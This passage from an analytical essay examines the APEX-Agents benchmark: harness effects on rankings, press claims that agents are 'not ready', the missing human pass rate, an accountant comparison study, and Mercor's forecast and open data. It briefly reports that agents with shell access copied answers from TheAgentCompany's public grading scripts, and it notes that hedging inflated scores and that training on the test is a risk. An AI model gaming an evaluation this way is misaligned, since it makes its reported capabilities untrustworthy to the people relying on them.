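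The setup affects the models' scores more than their order. A better harness changes a ranking only if it helps one model more than another, and the shell added 5.8 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.0 for GPT-5.5. Even a small difference like this can change the order when two models are this close. GPT-5.5 passed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 when the agents could save their own tools, although Opus 4.8 had the higher mean score with every set of tools.

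This suggests that the harness could have determined the order of models one or two points apart in the January ranking. It is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, unless it suited Kimi exceptionally badly. Flash's 5.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is about the size of the shell's effect, but to erase that lead, a different harness would have had to help Opus 4.5 without helping Flash. Law scores should be the easiest to compare between harnesses because they changed the least with the tools.

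The shell also helped less on APEX-Agents than on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. When the researchers ran the same comparison there, the shell raised mean scores by 22 to 25 points. On APEX-Agents, a shell lets the model open a contract faster, but the model still has to understand the contract.

### From 24% to "not ready"

The press drew broad conclusions from the January scores. In *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents*, Urwin (2026) wrote that agents were not ready to take over knowledge work, though he expected rapid progress. Quinn called them "nowhere close to replacing human expertise". Foody and colleagues at Mercor made the narrower claim that no model was ready to replace a professional "end-to-end".

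It takes several assumptions to get from a score of 24% to these conclusions:

- The score reflects what the models can do, and not a poor harness or faulty tasks.
- An answer that misses one criterion is useless.
- The tasks represent the job.
- A professional would have passed far more of them.
- The eight models represent agents in general, and will continue to do so for a while.

All-or-nothing grading is a bigger weakness in the benchmark than the harness. About a third of Gemini 3 Flash's runs met some but not all of the criteria, and a professional might have been able to finish that work. If better tools in the harness had given Flash another six points, it would still have failed 70% of its runs.

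Doubts about whether the tasks represent the job support the cautious reading, because client meetings and negotiations might be harder for an agent than the tasks in the test. Urwin quotes the AI strategist Andreas Welsch, who says that roles "are more than collections of tasks". That would be true whether an agent scored 24% or 84%, so the score doesn't support his argument.

There was also no agreed passing mark. GPT-5 had the top score, 64.2%, on Mercor's earlier test without tools, but Fortune (2026) reported that this fell short of the "production bar" for autonomous work. Readers need a passing mark to interpret the scores if 24% and 64% both count as "not ready".

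The best score on the original tasks had doubled by June, so the assumption about time was the first to prove wrong. This made Quinn's "nowhere close" a poor guide for anyone planning even a year ahead.

The three-quarters failure rate in the January results is reason enough to check an agent's work before it goes to clients, however well people would have done on the same tasks. An employer deciding whether to replace a professional with an agent also has to compare the agent's work with that professional's.

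### The missing human score

Vidgen and colleagues had experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch, but they report only the times and the problems found, not a pass rate. Flash completed about a quarter as many tasks as professionals would if they would pass 90% under the same criteria, but 60% as many if they would pass 40%. Grading the experts' 96 answers with the same rubrics would give a human pass rate with a margin of about 10 points either way, enough to tell 40% from 90%.

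GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks in January, but on GDPval, experts judged its work as good as or better than a professional's in 71% of comparisons, according to Brand and Burnham. Comparing the model with people explains only part of the gap, because GDPval's files are also cleaner and GPT-5.2 ran there with more reasoning.

Mercor's study of accountants gives a stronger reason not to assume that people would do well. Barton hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years of experience. They did four simplified tasks from the accounting benchmark, which involved closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

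| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 37% on average, from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The 37% includes partial credit, so it corresponds to a mean score, not Pass@1. The accountants' best result was about 90%, so apparently none of their attempts was completely correct. They would have scored 0% under the all-or-nothing rule of the January leaderboard, and by the press's reasoning that would mean licensed accountants are not ready for accounting work.

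The tasks explain much of this. Their writers had originally made them hard for AI models, with easily missed requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could make most of the table wrong. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

GPT-5, one of the January models, scored about 69% on the same accounting test, nearly twice the accountants' average, although it had passed only 18.3% of the APEX-Agents tasks. A model can therefore score low on a test designed to be hard for models and still outscore people on similar work.

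None of this gives a human score for APEX-Agents. The sample was small, with twelve people and four tasks, and accounting is not one of the three professions APEX-Agents covers. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks had more than twice as much experience as these accountants, and people like them might pass most of the tasks. Barton also cautions that the accounting tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out client communication. The study shows only that a claim of a high human pass rate needs evidence, and nobody has published any for APEX-Agents.

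### Was the 50% forecast right?

According to Briefly, Brendan Foody told Business Insider in early February 2026 that he expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of the year. At the time, the best scores were 29.8% overall and nearly 33% in consulting, the work he was discussing. Anthropic's leading model had just gained about 20 points in consulting with a single release, so scores could reach 50% by December even if progress became much slower.

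The forecast is hard to judge from Mercor's own scores on the original tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 49.6% in June, but hedging probably inflated that score. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% in July. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2% on the revised test, which Mercor adopted in September, so its result can't simply be counted as a success for the forecast.

Claude Opus 5 provides a rough conversion, because it scored 22.3 points higher on the revised test. Subtracting those points from Carbon's 84.2% gives about 62%. Points may not be worth the same at the top of the scale, so odds are a useful alternative. Opus 5's odds of passing a task rose from 0.77 to 1.92, a factor of 2.5. Dividing Carbon's odds by that factor gives:

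$$\frac{0.842 / 0.158}{2.5} \approx 2.13, \qquad \frac{2.13}{1 + 2.13} \approx 68\%$$

Both estimates are well above 50%, although they depend on a single model. Qwen4 Max's 59.1% in the Artificial Analysis rerun is also above 50%, with the caveat about its judge. In consulting, Mercor reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 80.0% of the revised tasks, which would still be 58.0% after a deduction of 22 points. Foody's forecast was probably too low, but it was more accurate than the headlines that had presented the January scores as a lasting limit.

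### Mercor's interest and the open data

Mercor, Foody's company, gains from rising scores as well as low ones, because rising scores suggest that its training data works. On the benchmark's web page, Mercor also offers to license more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts.

Outsiders can check the scores because Mercor released its harness and all 480 tasks, under a license that allows reuse with attribution. The same Mercor page also says that the full task set stays private, which is wrong for the original test. Both reruns depended on this release. Mercor also makes corrections publicly on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, where its entries concern a miscount of 31,200 runs instead of 30,720 and the addition of expert-made files for the 58 tasks whose output is a file.

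Publishing the answers also makes it easier to inflate scores. TechInformed warned in January that AI companies chasing a high rank would have an incentive to train on the test. Agents that can reach the answers can also look them up during a run. While developing their tests, the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers saw agents with a shell take answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading scripts, and had to block access. APEX-Agents has no web search, which makes looking up answers harder but doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. Later scores on the original tasks are less trustworthy than the January ones because the January models came out before the answers did.

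As Vidgen and colleagues describe it, the release does not include the experts' answers to the 96 tasks they did from scratch. An outside group would have to hire its own bankers, consultants and lawyers for about 130 hours to measure the human pass rate on a sample of that size.
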